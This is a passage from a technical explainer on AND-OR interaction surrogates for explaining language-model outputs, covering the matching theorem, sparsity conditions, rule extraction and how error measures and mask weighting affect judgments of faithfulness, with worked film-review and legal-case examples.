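The two-rule surrogate for the film review also looks good on this scale. The distance between the full and the empty prompt is 3.3, so four of the surrogate's eight errors are 0, three are about −0.03, and the error on the full prompt is −0.09. The comparison would be informative because this surrogate has only two rules.

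Zhang and colleagues never state how many rules their plotted surrogates had, so the plots are not evidence that a short list of rules reproduces the scores. Their general definition of the surrogate includes only rules whose effects exceed a threshold, which suggests a shortened list. But they present the plots as a check of the matching theorem, and the proof just before them covers every subset. The small errors in the plots are consistent with either reading, because the procedure can adjust each score before computing the effects, by up to 1% of the difference between the scores for the full and empty prompts. This adjustment keeps tiny fluctuations from turning into rules. Even a complete surrogate could therefore miss by up to 0.01 on their scale, and only larger errors would be a sign of dropped rules.

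The sorted curves also pool masks from different inputs, so part of their height comes from differences between inputs. Each input has its own constant, which can account for some of those differences by itself. A mismatch that matters within one prompt can therefore look small on a curve that covers many prompts.

The wording in the legal study suggests that its plot used a complete surrogate. According to the caption, the experiment verifies that the surrogate's score equals the model's on all 2^n masks, and the theorem behind it includes every subset. If the scores are exactly equal, a shortened surrogate could have produced them only if the dropped rules added nothing on any mask. The researchers give no error figures. Yet in the main text they conclude from this test, and a second one showing that most effects are small, that "the few extracted" rules can mimic the model's reasoning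 on masked cases.

The two tests do not show that the weak rules can be dropped, because many small effects can add up to a large one. In one of the study's cases, an assault case scored with the 7-billion-parameter legal model SaulLM-7B-Instruct, the 50 strongest rules had an average strength of 0.078, ignoring signs, and the remaining 1,998 had an average of 0.005. The strengths therefore add up to about 3.9 for the strong rules and about 10 for the weak ones. All of these rules fire on the full prompt. Dropping the weak ones is harmless only if their positive and negative effects nearly cancel, both on the full prompt and on the other masks, and a plot of the complete surrogate cannot show whether they do.

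Chen and colleagues published plots of both kinds in 2024 and described them clearly enough to tell apart. The first plot covers two sizes of BERT, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews. It uses "all interactions", so the surrogate is complete except for a small error term that they removed from each score. They capped that term at 2% of the difference between the scores on the full and empty prompts, so a close match was certain in advance.

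The second plot uses only the rules with large effects, so the surrogate could have failed to match the model. Chen and colleagues took 15-token sentences, treated every token as a unit, and compared the shortened surrogate with the smaller BERT model on all 32,768 masks of a sentence. They report a good fit and shade the errors in the plot, but they don't give numbers for the errors or say how many rules they kept. This is the only one of these plots that clearly counts as evidence for a shortened surrogate. However, it tests a small model trained for a single classification task, which is quite different from the models that later studies explain.

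### What the theorem guarantees

Some of the confusion arises because the papers present an exact equality and an approximation as a single theorem, which makes the approximation seem more certain than it is. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states the theorem as one chain of formulas that begins with an exact equality over all subsets and ends with an approximation that keeps only the rules above a threshold. The equality holds for any table of numbers, but the approximation holds only if the dropped effects stay small in total, which depends on the model and the prompt. The proofs that few rules are enough also need assumptions about how the model's scores respond to masking.

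*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the legal study, varies in how much it claims. It says that the theorem "partially guarantees" that one can roughly treat each rule as a pattern that the language model uses. A label in the opening illustration makes a stronger claim, that the matching property guarantees the faithfulness of the explanation. The conclusion is more cautious, saying that matching and the small number of strong rules together provide "mathematical support".

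Even "partially" overstates the support from the theorem alone, since the theorem also applies to the die rolls, which have no pattern to describe. The combined claim is easier to defend. The complete rule list contains exactly the same information as the score table, so a researcher who finds that a handful of rules reproduces nearly all the scores has learned something about them, because a table of random numbers would almost never allow it. That support comes from how few rules are needed, while the theorem ensures that the complete list leaves nothing out.

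Lou and colleagues list four properties, including matching, that together are meant to make the explanation faithful. The other three are that the surrogate has a small number of strong rules, that different models trained for the same task share many rules, and that a rule found in several inputs usually favours the same answer. An experiment could refute these three claims, but not the identity.

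Lu Chen, the legal study's lead author, had earlier led the 2024 paper that warned against treating a match as a guarantee of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also argued there that a rule found in only one of several models trained for the same task does not look like a faithful concept, even if the list it belongs to is short and matches every score. They limited their claim to the words they had chosen as units, writing that when the rest of the sentence stays in place as background, a match does not mean that the rules explain how the model combines all the words.

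## Finding a short list of rules

A prompt of ten units has about 2,000 possible AND and OR rules, too many to read. The complete surrogate matches the score table for any split into an AND part and an OR part, so researchers can look for a split that gives most rules tiny effects and then delete those rules. The short list is a fair substitute for the full one only if the combined effect of the deleted rules is small.

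### The extraction step by step

Zhang and colleagues give the full procedure in pseudocode. Chen and colleagues use a close variant, and so does *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, the study of legal verdicts.

1. Run the model on all 2^n masks and record the scores v(T).
2. For every mask T, write the AND part as 0.5·v(T) + γ(T) and the OR part as 0.5·v(T) − γ(T). Each mask has its own adjustable number γ(T), which cancels when the two parts are added.
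3. Compute the AND effects from the AND parts and the OR effects from the OR parts.
4. Adjust all the γ values to make the sum of the absolute effects, Σ ( |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| ), as small as possible.
5. Delete every rule whose absolute effect is at or below a threshold τ.

Setting every γ to zero splits each score equally between the two parts. For the film review with "dull" (1), "boring" (2) and "truly" (3), this produces 13 non-zero effects with an absolute sum of 6.7. The split used earlier for this review does much better, and the table shows the γ values that produce it.

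| Units kept | Score | γ | AND part | OR part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.0 | −0.50 | −1.0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1.0 | −1.50 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| {2} | 1.0 | −1.50 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| {3} | −0.9 | −0.45 | −0.9 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 1.0 | −1.50 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| {1,3} | 2.1 | −0.95 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| {2,3} | 1.1 | −1.45 | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| {1,2,3} | 2.3 | −0.85 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

It leaves the four effects calculated earlier, which are 2.0, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1. Their absolute values sum to 3.3. No split can give a lower sum, because every rule fires on the full prompt, so the effects must add up to the difference between the full prompt's score and the empty prompt's, which is 2.3 + 1.0 = 3.3.

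Step 4 uses an idea from LASSO, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. Ordinary LASSO loses some accuracy by doing this, but step 4 keeps the fit exact. The error comes from the deletions in step 5. The search is easy in principle because each effect is a linear function of the γ values, so the sum of the effects' absolute values has no local minimum worse than the global one. Several splits can still tie for the best.

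Zhang and colleagues correct each score by at most 1% of the difference between the scores of the full and the empty prompt, but these corrections can add up. The effect of a rule on k units combines 2^k scores, so the corrections can change it by up to 2^k percent of that difference, which is 2% for a single word and 128% for a rule on seven words.

The number of rules kept depends on the threshold τ. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set τ at 5% of the largest effect. In the film review, that is 0.1, which removes the rule on "truly" but keeps the rule on all three words. The two-rule surrogate requires τ to be at least 0.2 and below 1.0. A count of rules therefore means little without the threshold, and the legal study describes its threshold only as "small".

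### What OR rules save

An OR rule fires unless the mask hides all of its units. Let x be 1 for a unit that the mask keeps and 0 for one that it hides. An OR rule on k units with effect w then contributes

w · [ 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − x_k) ]

Multiplying out the brackets gives one AND rule for every non-empty set of the k units, with effect +w for sets of odd size and −w for sets of even size. One OR rule therefore replaces 2^k − 1 AND rules. For "dull" and "boring", it replaces three AND rules with effects of 2.0, 2.0 and −2.0. This replacement lowers the absolute sum for the film review from 7.3 with AND rules alone to 3.3.

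The number of AND rules needed to replace one OR rule grows quickly with the number of units. If a review contained ten complaints, any one of which was enough to settle the verdict, it would take 1,023 AND rules to replace a single OR rule. Likewise, replacing an AND rule on k units takes 2^k − 1 OR rules, so a method needs both kinds to keep the list short. Chen and colleagues give the example of a function of five variables that takes four rules when one is an OR rule and six when all are AND rules.

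### The sparsity theorem

Even the best split gives a short list of rules only if the scores have the right structure. Ren and colleagues prove that they do under three conditions. Their proof concerns AND rules and uses the average gain ū(m), which is the model's score minus its score on the empty prompt, averaged over all masks that keep exactly m units.

- **No very high-order rules.** Every rule on more than M units has an effect of zero, for some M smaller than n.
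- **Keeping more helps on average.** If m′ ≤ m, then ū(m′) ≤ ū(m).
- **Masking does not make the score collapse.** If m′ ≤ m, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m), for some positive constant p.

When m′ = 1 and m = 10, the third condition requires a single kept word to preserve, on average, at least 10% of the full prompt's gain if p = 1, or about 3% if p = 1.5. The three-word example satisfies the second condition, with average gains of 1.37, 2.4 and 3.3, and satisfies the third with p of about 0.81. Strictly speaking, it breaks the first condition, because the AND rule on all three words has an effect of 0.2 instead of zero.

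From these conditions Ren and colleagues derive a limit on A(k), the sum of the effects of all rules on k units. It grows roughly like a power of n with an exponent near p, while the number of possible rules on k units grows much faster for most k. The step from a limited sum to a limited number of rules is short. If R(k) rules of order k have absolute effects of at least τ, the absolute effects of that order total at least τ · R(k). Hence

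R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / ( τ · |η(k)| )

where η(k) is the sum of the effects of order k divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 when all the effects are positive and close to 0 when positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

The guarantee is weakest when effects cancel. If only 1% of the total remains after cancellation, the limit on the number of rules is a hundred times higher than with no cancellation. The legal study reports that more than 60% of the effects in its rule lists cancel, and its results range from 63% to 98%, apart from 30% for SaulLM on one dataset. At 98%, the limit would be more than fifty times higher. This figure is only a rough guide, because the study pools rules of different orders and includes OR rules. The limit also cannot be used to predict sparsity in advance, because calculating η(k) requires the full set of effects.

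The legal study covers OR rules by applying the theorem with "kept" and "masked" exchanged. The search over γ creates an AND part and an OR part. The theorem's conditions must hold for the AND part and, with the same exchange, for the OR part. The checks by Ren and colleagues apply to the model's whole score.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

Ren and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and treated ten words in each sentence as units. These models are small by 2026 standards.

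For the first condition, Ren and colleagues argue that a rule which stops working when any one of 100 words is missing would be an overfitted pattern that networks seldom learn. In their tests, high-order effects were usually close to zero. The condition is plausible for ordinary prose, but less so for a logic puzzle or a computer program, where one missing premise or bracket can invalidate the whole thing. Whether it holds also depends on training. Zhang and colleagues found that prolonged fine-tuning gives models many new high-order rules with opposing signs. When Ren and colleagues computed their limit, they set M at 9, which excludes only the single rule on all ten words.

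The average gain rose steadily in 85% to 90% of the sentences, as the second condition requires. It can rise even if some words count against the answer. When the words' effects simply add up, the average gain is proportional to the number of words kept, so one decisive word at the end does not by itself violate the condition.

Negation can make the second condition fail. For example, if the review is "not good" and the answer is "negative", "good" alone might lower the score by 3, "not" alone might leave it unchanged, and the two together might raise it by 3. The average gain would then be 0 with no words shown, −1.5 with one word and 3 with both, which violates the condition. The condition can also fail when researchers score the correct answer to a question that the model gets wrong, because showing the model more of the question may lower that score.

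The third condition fails when words are useless without one another. Suppose a prompt places Anna in Paris and Ben in Rome, and ends with a question about where Ben is. The units are the two cities, Anna's name and both mentions of Ben, and the score for "Rome" rises by 4 only if the mask keeps "Rome" and both mentions of Ben. The average gain is then 0 when the mask keeps one or two units, 0.4 when it keeps three, 1.6 when it keeps four and 4 when it keeps all five. No value of p satisfies the condition, because a single unit preserves none of the gain.

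Real models behave less starkly, since "Rome" alone would probably make "Rome" a more likely answer. Ren and colleagues measured values of p between about 0.9 and 1.5, while the legal study cites a usual range of 1.5 to 2.0. p also depends on the baseline, because a mask token that confuses the model can make the score drop sharply for reasons unrelated to the missing words.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. A prompt that breaks one can still have a short list of rules, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. "Not good" needs two rules, −3 for "good" and +6 for the pair, and the question about Ben needs only one. In the sentences whose average gain did not rise steadily, Ren and colleagues still found only 43 to 80 rules on average.

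Some functions need a long list of rules. Ren and colleagues give the example of a score that switches between −1 and +1 with each additional unit kept. A rule on k units then has an effect of 2^k or −2^k, so the effects reach 1,024 for ten units although no score exceeds 1. Stacked negations behave similarly on a small scale, because each one reverses the meaning again. If three words in a prompt each flip the sign of the score, expressing the score with AND rules takes eight terms, including the constant. People rarely write sentences with many more than three reversals.

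### How short the lists are

Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 5% of the largest effect and found an average of 29 to 51 rules per sentence, out of 1,023 possible AND rules. Their theoretical limit averaged 184 to 293, so most of the evidence for short lists comes from the measurement rather than the proof. For OPT-1.3B, the average was about 29 and the standard deviation was 52, so some sentences needed several times as many rules as the average.

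The legal study reports that about 0.5% of its rules, roughly 10 out of 2,048, have salient effects. However, its analysis of individual cases covers the 50 strongest rules, or 2.4%. These figures imply different cutoffs for the list.

For their fine-tuned models, Zhang and colleagues cite a typical range of 50 to 150 rules per input and credit it to Ren and colleagues, whose own averages are mostly lower. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues take 20 inputs for each combination of model and dataset, pool the effects, divide them by the largest one and plot them in descending order. The curve drops steeply towards zero. It may be less steep for a typical input, because when the effects are pooled, one input with a very strong rule makes the rules of the other 19 look weak.

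Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*. They study distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and compute AND rules for thirteen words of each instruction. For a representative input, the small model's effects were spread "relatively flat" before distillation and peaked sharply near zero afterwards. Across the dataset, ordinary fine-tuning did not produce the same concentration.

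This is hard to reconcile with the view that any well-trained language model relies on a few rules. The undistilled models include OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, two of the three in which Ren and colleagues found short lists. However, Wang and colleagues use a different set-up, scoring whole answers and replacing hidden words with a mask token. They also leave out OR rules, and without these, one simple pattern can require many entries. Whatever the cause, sparsity seems to depend on the set-up as well as the model.

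Wang and colleagues measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all effects are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few rules account for nearly all of the total. For rules on five or more words, the distilled models had coefficients between about 0.45 and 0.61. If the model's scores were independent random draws from a normal distribution, the coefficient for the same rules would be about 0.50, because noise grows with the order of a rule and so produces some large effects and many smaller ones. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the model uses a short list of patterns. The finding that distillation concentrates the effects can still be right, because it rests on comparing models under the same method.

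### What the deleted rules add up to

Even when the curve is steep, the weak rules can have a large total strength. In the assault case from the legal study, the weak SaulLM rules total about 10, against 3.9 for the 50 strongest. When BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model, scores the same case, the 50 strongest rules average 0.048 and the rest average 0.004, so the kept rules total 2.4 and the deleted ones about 8. For both models, the deleted rules have around three times the total strength of the rules that people read. For the film review, they have a tenth, 0.3 against 3.0.

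The averages are not enough to determine how far the deleted effects cancel. Removing all 1,998 weak rules in the SaulLM case would shift the score of the full prompt by about 10 if their effects had the same sign, and typically by about 0.3 if each sign were set by a coin flip. Even the smaller shift is as large as the effect of the rule on "dissatisfaction", which the legal study singles out as a flaw in the model's reasoning.

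Anyone with the full list can calculate the shift on the full prompt without running the model again, by subtracting the constant and the kept effects from the score. The shift can differ on other masks. Suppose the deleted rules include one on "anger" with an effect of +0.2 and an AND rule on "anger" and "causing" with an effect of −0.2. They cancel on the full prompt, but when the mask hides "causing", the first one still fires and the shortened surrogate is 0.2 too low. The effect of deleting rules therefore has to be measured as the shortened surrogate's error over all the masks. The cancellation figures in the legal study don't measure this error, because they cover the rules that stay on the list.

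### Comparing the list with a control

The search for γ produces zeros even when the scores follow no pattern. A prompt of ten units has 2,046 AND and OR effects but only 1,023 score differences from the empty prompt to explain. By a standard result in linear programming, some split with the smallest sum of absolute effects has at most 1,023 non-zero effects. So at least half of the effects can be exactly zero for any table of scores, even a table of random numbers.

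The eight die rolls used earlier to test the matching theorem show how far this goes. With AND rules alone, the absolute effects sum to 18. The best split lowers that to 14, for example with these seven rules and a constant of 3:

- single words: +1 for {1} and −1 for {2}
- OR rules: +2 for {1,3} and −1 for {2,3}
- AND rules: −2 for {1,2}, +3 for {2,3} and −4 for {1,2,3}

Half of the 14 possible effects for the die rolls are now zero, even though the rolls contain no pattern. The film review has four rules, two of them very weak, and the absolute values of its effects add up to less than half the total for AND rules alone. This difference between the review and the die is better evidence of structure than the number of zeros.

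A tester can make this comparison for any prompt by shuffling the model's scores among the masks and repeating the extraction with the same settings. Shuffling keeps the same scores but removes any connection between them and the words. The comparison needs no new model runs. Zhang and colleagues report that computing all the rules for an input takes 30 to 50 seconds, so twenty shuffles should take no more than about 17 minutes. The number of rules needed to reach a given accuracy is a better measure than the number of rules with effects above 5% of the largest, because shuffling also increases the largest effect and therefore the 5% threshold.

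Ren and colleagues found an average of 29 to 51 AND rules with effects above 5% of the largest effect. By a rough calculation, about 600 of the 1,023 AND rules would exceed that threshold if the scores on ten words were independent noise, so their score tables clearly have structure. The calculation does not carry over to the AND-OR lists, because the search over γ, the correction of the scores and sometimes a learned baseline all favour sparsity.

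Even if the model's scores give a shorter list of rules than shuffled scores do, the model may not have learned those rules. Any table of scores in which the words' effects mostly add up gives a short list, and a network with random weights might produce such a table because its output changes smoothly as words are removed. Repeating the extraction on an untrained copy of the model would test this. It would also test the claim by Ren and colleagues that sparsity comes from the task and not from the network's architecture.

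*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such controls. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent brain activity. The paper argues that several popular methods for explaining AI can similarly produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives.

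A fair control for AND-OR rules has to repeat every step that helps shorten the list. If the researchers trained the baseline to make the trained model's rules sparse, as in the legal study, they should also train a new baseline for the untrained model. Otherwise, the trained model's list could be shorter just because of the extra tuning.

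## Measuring the error of a shortened surrogate

A shortened surrogate doesn't match the model's score on some of the masks. Researchers usually average these errors, and the average can look excellent even when the surrogate is clearly off on the prompt it is supposed to explain. The film review is a small example. Its two-rule surrogate starts from −1, adds 2 if the mask keeps "dull" (1) or "boring" (2), and adds 1 if it keeps both "dull" and "truly" (3).

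| Units kept | Model's score | Surrogate's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {2} | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {3} | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| {1,2} | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| {2,3} | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| {1,2,3} | 2.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 |

The largest error falls on the full prompt. The method makes this likely because the surrogate is always exact on the empty prompt, and more of the deleted rules would have fired when the mask keeps more units. But deleted effects with opposite signs can cancel, so the full prompt isn't always the worst case.

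### Four measures of error

R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the model's scores:

R² = 1 − Σ (h − v)² / Σ (v − v̄)²

Here h is the surrogate's score, v is the model's score, v̄ is the model's mean score, and both sums run over all masks. In the film review, the squared errors add up to 0.12. The mean score is 0.825 and the squared distances from it add up to 10.275, so R² is 1 − 0.12/10.275 = 0.988. Kang and colleagues define faithfulness by this formula.

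R² is a ratio, so it doesn't give the size of the errors. The model's eight scores have a standard deviation of 1.13. If it were only 0.12, the same errors would give an R² of about zero.

The root mean squared error is in the same units as the score. For the film review it is √(0.12/8) = 0.12 log-odds. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) computes it on probabilities instead, which gives less weight to the same log-odds error when the probability is far from 50%. An error of 0.3 log-odds shifts a probability by about 7 percentage points near 50%, but by about 3 points near 91%.

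R² and root mean squared error don't show where the errors are. A surrogate with a single error of 0.35 and seven perfect matches would have almost the same values of both as this one. Smoothed plots can also hide large individual errors. Lou and colleagues tested lists of the 50, 100, 150 and 200 strongest rules for a LLaMA model on every mask, then sorted the masks by score and plotted the average error of every 50 neighbouring masks. If the surrogate missed the full prompt's score by 3 and matched the other 49 masks in its group, the plot would show an error of 0.06.

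The largest error over all masks, 0.3 in the film review, avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues use it in their formal statement of fidelity, which requires the error to stay below a small number ε on every mask. But the largest error doesn't show whether the surrogate is that far off on one mask or on five hundred. Computing it also requires the full score table, because a sample of masks can miss the worst one.

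The fourth measure divides the error on the full prompt by |v(full) − v(∅)|, the scale Zhang and colleagues use for their histogram. For the film review, the rules leave 0.3/3.3, or about 9%, of that difference unexplained.

This scale fails when the full and empty prompts have similar scores. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022), a paper on measuring interactions, describes a team of eleven people in which each person adds 1 to the output and each pair reduces it through friction. If each pair subtracts 0.2, five or six people produce 3, but all eleven produce 0, the same as nobody, so dividing by the difference is impossible. A review that mixes praise and criticism could also score about the same as the empty prompt, so a report should give the error in log-odds as well.

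### Agreement on the decision

Some users only want to know which answer the model prefers. For them, the natural measure is the share of masks on which the surrogate and the model make the same decision, much as Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity for TREPAN. In the film review, the two-rule surrogate's score has the same sign as the model's on all eight masks.

The measure is loose because it ignores how confident the model is. As Burger points out, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label. The measure can also be too strict, because a small error flips the decision when the model's score is close to zero.

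The sign of the score doesn't always give the decision, either. When a question has four options, the model may choose one with a probability of 40%, which has log-odds of −0.4. The summed log-odds of a longer answer can also be positive when the answer is unlikely. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.2, its score is 3.2, but the whole answer has a probability of about 20%. To check decisions in such cases, the tester needs to compare the answer with its alternatives, which requires a score and a surrogate for each option.

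### Comparison with simpler surrogates

A much simpler surrogate might do nearly as well as the two-rule surrogate, which has an R² of 0.988. The table compares the two-rule surrogate with the best constant and the best model with one weight per word, both fitted by least squares to the eight scores. The model with one weight per word has a constant of −0.8 and weights of 1.55 for "dull", 1.05 for "boring" and 0.65 for "truly".

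| Measure | Constant | One weight per word | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0 | 0.764 | 0.988 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Largest error | 1.83 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Error on the full prompt | 1.48 (45%) | 0.15 (5%) | 0.30 (9%) |
| Same decision | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The constant always predicts "negative" and still agrees with the model on six of eight masks, so a surrogate with 75% agreement does no better here than a constant. The simple weights match every decision, and their error on the full prompt is half that of the two rules.

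That close match is mostly luck, as hiding a single word shows. The weights predict that removing "boring" from the full prompt will lower the score by 1.05, while the two-rule surrogate predicts no change. The model's score falls by only 0.2. Reporting only the error on the full prompt would therefore make the wrong surrogate look better.

Burger combines such comparisons into a single number, called Target-Model Skill:

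skill = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared error) / (reference's mean squared error)

This is R² when the reference is the best constant. When the reference is a model with one weight per word, the two-rule surrogate has a skill of 1 − 0.12/2.42 = 0.95 over all masks, so it removes 95% of the simpler model's squared error. On the full prompt alone, its skill is 1 − 0.09/0.0225 = −3, because its squared error there is four times the simpler model's.

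The fit of the simple weights also indicates how close the language model is to linear. *Faithful to What?* uses the R² of a linear surrogate as a "linearity score" for a neural network. In the film review, separate words account for 76% of the variation, leaving 24% for rules about combinations. If one weight per word already gave an R² of 0.98, a similar R² for an AND-OR surrogate would not show that its combination rules matter.

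### How the weighting of masks changes the result

All the averages so far count every mask equally. For long prompts, this means testing the surrogate almost entirely on text with about half its words missing. With 100 units, about 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60, and only about 15 in a billion billion keep 90 or more.

High-order AND rules hardly matter to such an average. An AND rule on k units fires on a share of 2^−k of all masks. If its effect is w, it adds

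w² · 2^−k · (1 − 2^−k)

to the variance of the scores when taken by itself. For a rule on ten units with an effect of 3, this is 0.009. Suppose the scores of a long prompt have the same variance as those of the film review, 1.28, and the surrogate is perfect except that it lacks this rule. Its R² is then 0.993, but its score for the real prompt is off by 3 log-odds, a factor of 20 in the odds.

High-order OR rules are just as easy to miss. An OR rule on ten units fires on all but one in 1,024 masks, so on average it is almost indistinguishable from a constant. Leaving it out and adding its effect to the constant causes an error only when the mask hides all ten units.

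To focus the test on the real prompt, researchers can give more weight to masks that hide little. A simple way is to keep each unit independently with a probability p above one half. LIME, the method that explains a prediction with one weight per word, does it differently. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, explain that it first draws the number of words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words at random. When it fits its weights, a text with a share t of its words deleted counts with the factor

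exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²) )

where ν is a setting called the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. The factor is 0.98 when a tenth of the words are missing, 0.50 when half are missing and 0.02 when nine tenths are missing. *LEMON* (2026), a method for inputs that combine several kinds of data, also reduces the weight of a mask according to the share of units it hides.

Tsai and colleagues describe a weighting that leads to Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a total among the members of a team. This weighting gives more weight to masks that are nearly full or nearly empty, and it requires an exact match on the full and the empty prompt. The table shows the share of the total weight that each scheme gives to masks that keep at least 90 of 100 units.

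| Weighting | Share of weight on masks keeping 90 or more of 100 units |
|---|---|
| All masks equal | 0.0000000000000015% |
| LIME's default for text | about 20% |
| Shapley weighting, without the full and empty prompts | about 29% |
| Each unit kept with probability 0.9 | about 58% |

Weighting changes the result even for a three-word prompt. If each word has a 90% chance of staying, the full prompt gets 73% of the weight. The two-rule surrogate's R² then drops from 0.988 to 0.79, and its root mean squared error rises from 0.12 to 0.26. A model with one weight per word, refitted under the same weighting, now does better, with an R² of 0.88.

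Refitting the constant and the two effects under the new weighting brings R² back to 0.99 without adding a rule, so the error came from the sizes of the effects rather than the choice of rules. The original effects were too small near the full prompt because they left out what the deleted rules contributed there. However, the refitted effects are no longer Harsanyi dividends, so they no longer isolate what a group of words adds beyond its smaller subsets.

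The weighting also affects how important individual words appear in the explanation. In the model with one weight per word, the weight of "boring" falls from 1.05 to 0.36 when words have a 90% chance of staying, and the weight of "truly" rises from 0.65 to 1.16. "Dull" is then almost always present, so "boring" matters little, and "truly", which adds something only next to "dull", matters more.

*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) gives a cleaner example, a majority vote among three people. The outcome is 1 if at least two of them take part and 0 otherwise. In the best approximation that uses only single and pair effects, the effect of a pair is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the third person takes part. The effect therefore changes with p even though the voting rule stays the same. It is 0 at p =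 0.5 and −0.8 at p = 0.9. If the third person is nearly always present, either of the other two is enough, so they look like substitutes. If the third person is nearly always absent, both of the others are needed and the effect is positive.

Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar reversal in LIME. In one review, the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

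So no weighting is neutral, but some suit a given purpose better than others. To explain why the model answered this prompt as it did, small changes to the prompt matter most. Masks that hide few words also leave the text more natural, but they barely test OR rules. With a 90% chance of keeping each word, only 1% of masks hide both "dull" and "boring", so the strongest rule in the film review is almost constant. Equal weights test that rule far better, which is a good reason to report the error under both weightings.

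A more direct test of the surrogate near the full prompt is to remove the few units it ranks as most influential and measure how much the model's output changes. This checks whether the surrogate has found units that matter, but not whether it predicts the new score correctly. Kang and colleagues run this test and also measure R² on 10,000 random masks per input. In the removal test, they divide the change by the full prompt's score, which makes the result hard to interpret when that score is near zero.

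### Errors near the input being explained

Two studies from 2026 measured how misleading good averages can be. Both used tabular or synthetic data and surrogates that are simpler than AND-OR rules, so their numbers do not apply directly to prompts.

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then picked 50 points where it gave the two crescents nearly equal probabilities (between 0.49 and 0.51). For each point, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate, which has one weight per coordinate, to 3,000 random points nearby and tested it on 4,500 new ones.

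| Region | Share of test points | Mean squared error | Skill compared with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest (distance below 0.3) | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| Middle (0.3 to 0.7) | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Farthest (0.7 or more) | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The error closest to the explained points was twice the overall average. The overall average barely reflects this because it weights each region by its share of the test points. The surrogate's probability was off by an average of 0.19 at the explained points. The gap may be smaller for other inputs, since Burger chose points on the network's decision boundary, where its output can change quickly.

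Two further experiments support Burger's advice to report the validity of the altered inputs and the sensitivity of the explanation separately from fidelity. One compared ways of generating altered inputs from strongly correlated data. Preserving the correlation reduced the share of unusual combinations from 38% to 1% with medium noise, but it did nothing to prevent the impossible values in the census data.

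In the other experiment, on 250 census cases, shuffling the features of the altered inputs changed which feature had the largest weight in 20% of cases, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066. Some of that instability is sampling noise, because drawing a new sample from the same records changed the top feature in 8% of cases. With LIME's own generator, the top feature changed in 90% of cases and the error rose to 0.017, so fidelity and stability can also worsen together.

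Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) studied what happens when an explanation does not have to match the model on the input it explains. They trained neural networks on 16 tabular datasets and explained ten predictions from each, with at most five non-zero weights per explanation. Every method received the same 5,000 altered inputs, in which each feature had a 73% chance of keeping its original value. Their two methods force the explanation to reproduce the model's output on the original input, but LIME does not, and it missed that output in all 160 cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, LIME's average error for each dataset ranged from 0.03 to 0.78.

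The comparison of methods used two kinds of error. The fidelity error is the usual average squared difference between the explanation's output and the model's, taken here over the whole neighbourhood. The relevance error measures how much the model's output on certain other inputs differs from its output on the original. It covers only inputs whose weighted features add up to the same total as the original's, so that the explanation gives them the same value.

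On new samples, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact version of Koriche and colleagues' method on 14 of the 16 datasets. But its relevance error was higher on 15 datasets and tied on the other, and was typically about 1.3 times as large. On Nomao, one of the classification datasets, LIME's fidelity error was 0.190 against 0.227 for the exact method, but its relevance error was 0.405 against 0.225. LIME's advantage in fidelity tended to be larger where it missed the original output by more, with a correlation of 0.92, so it fitted the neighbourhood better partly because it fitted the input itself less closely. Even with 100,000 samples, LIME had a higher relevance error than Koriche and colleagues' methods had with 100, on the four datasets where they varied the sample size.

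The comparison somewhat favours the paper's own methods, because its framework was designed to keep the relevance error low and LIME was not. The relevance error can also be zero when a surrogate fits poorly. In the film review, the model with one weight per word gives a different total for each of the eight masks, so its relevance error is zero because no other mask has the same total as the full prompt.

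The idea is more useful for a short rule list. The two-rule surrogate scores both the full prompt and the mask that hides only "boring" at 2.0. The model's scores are 2.3 and 2.1, so the explanation leaves out the 0.2 that "boring" contributes.

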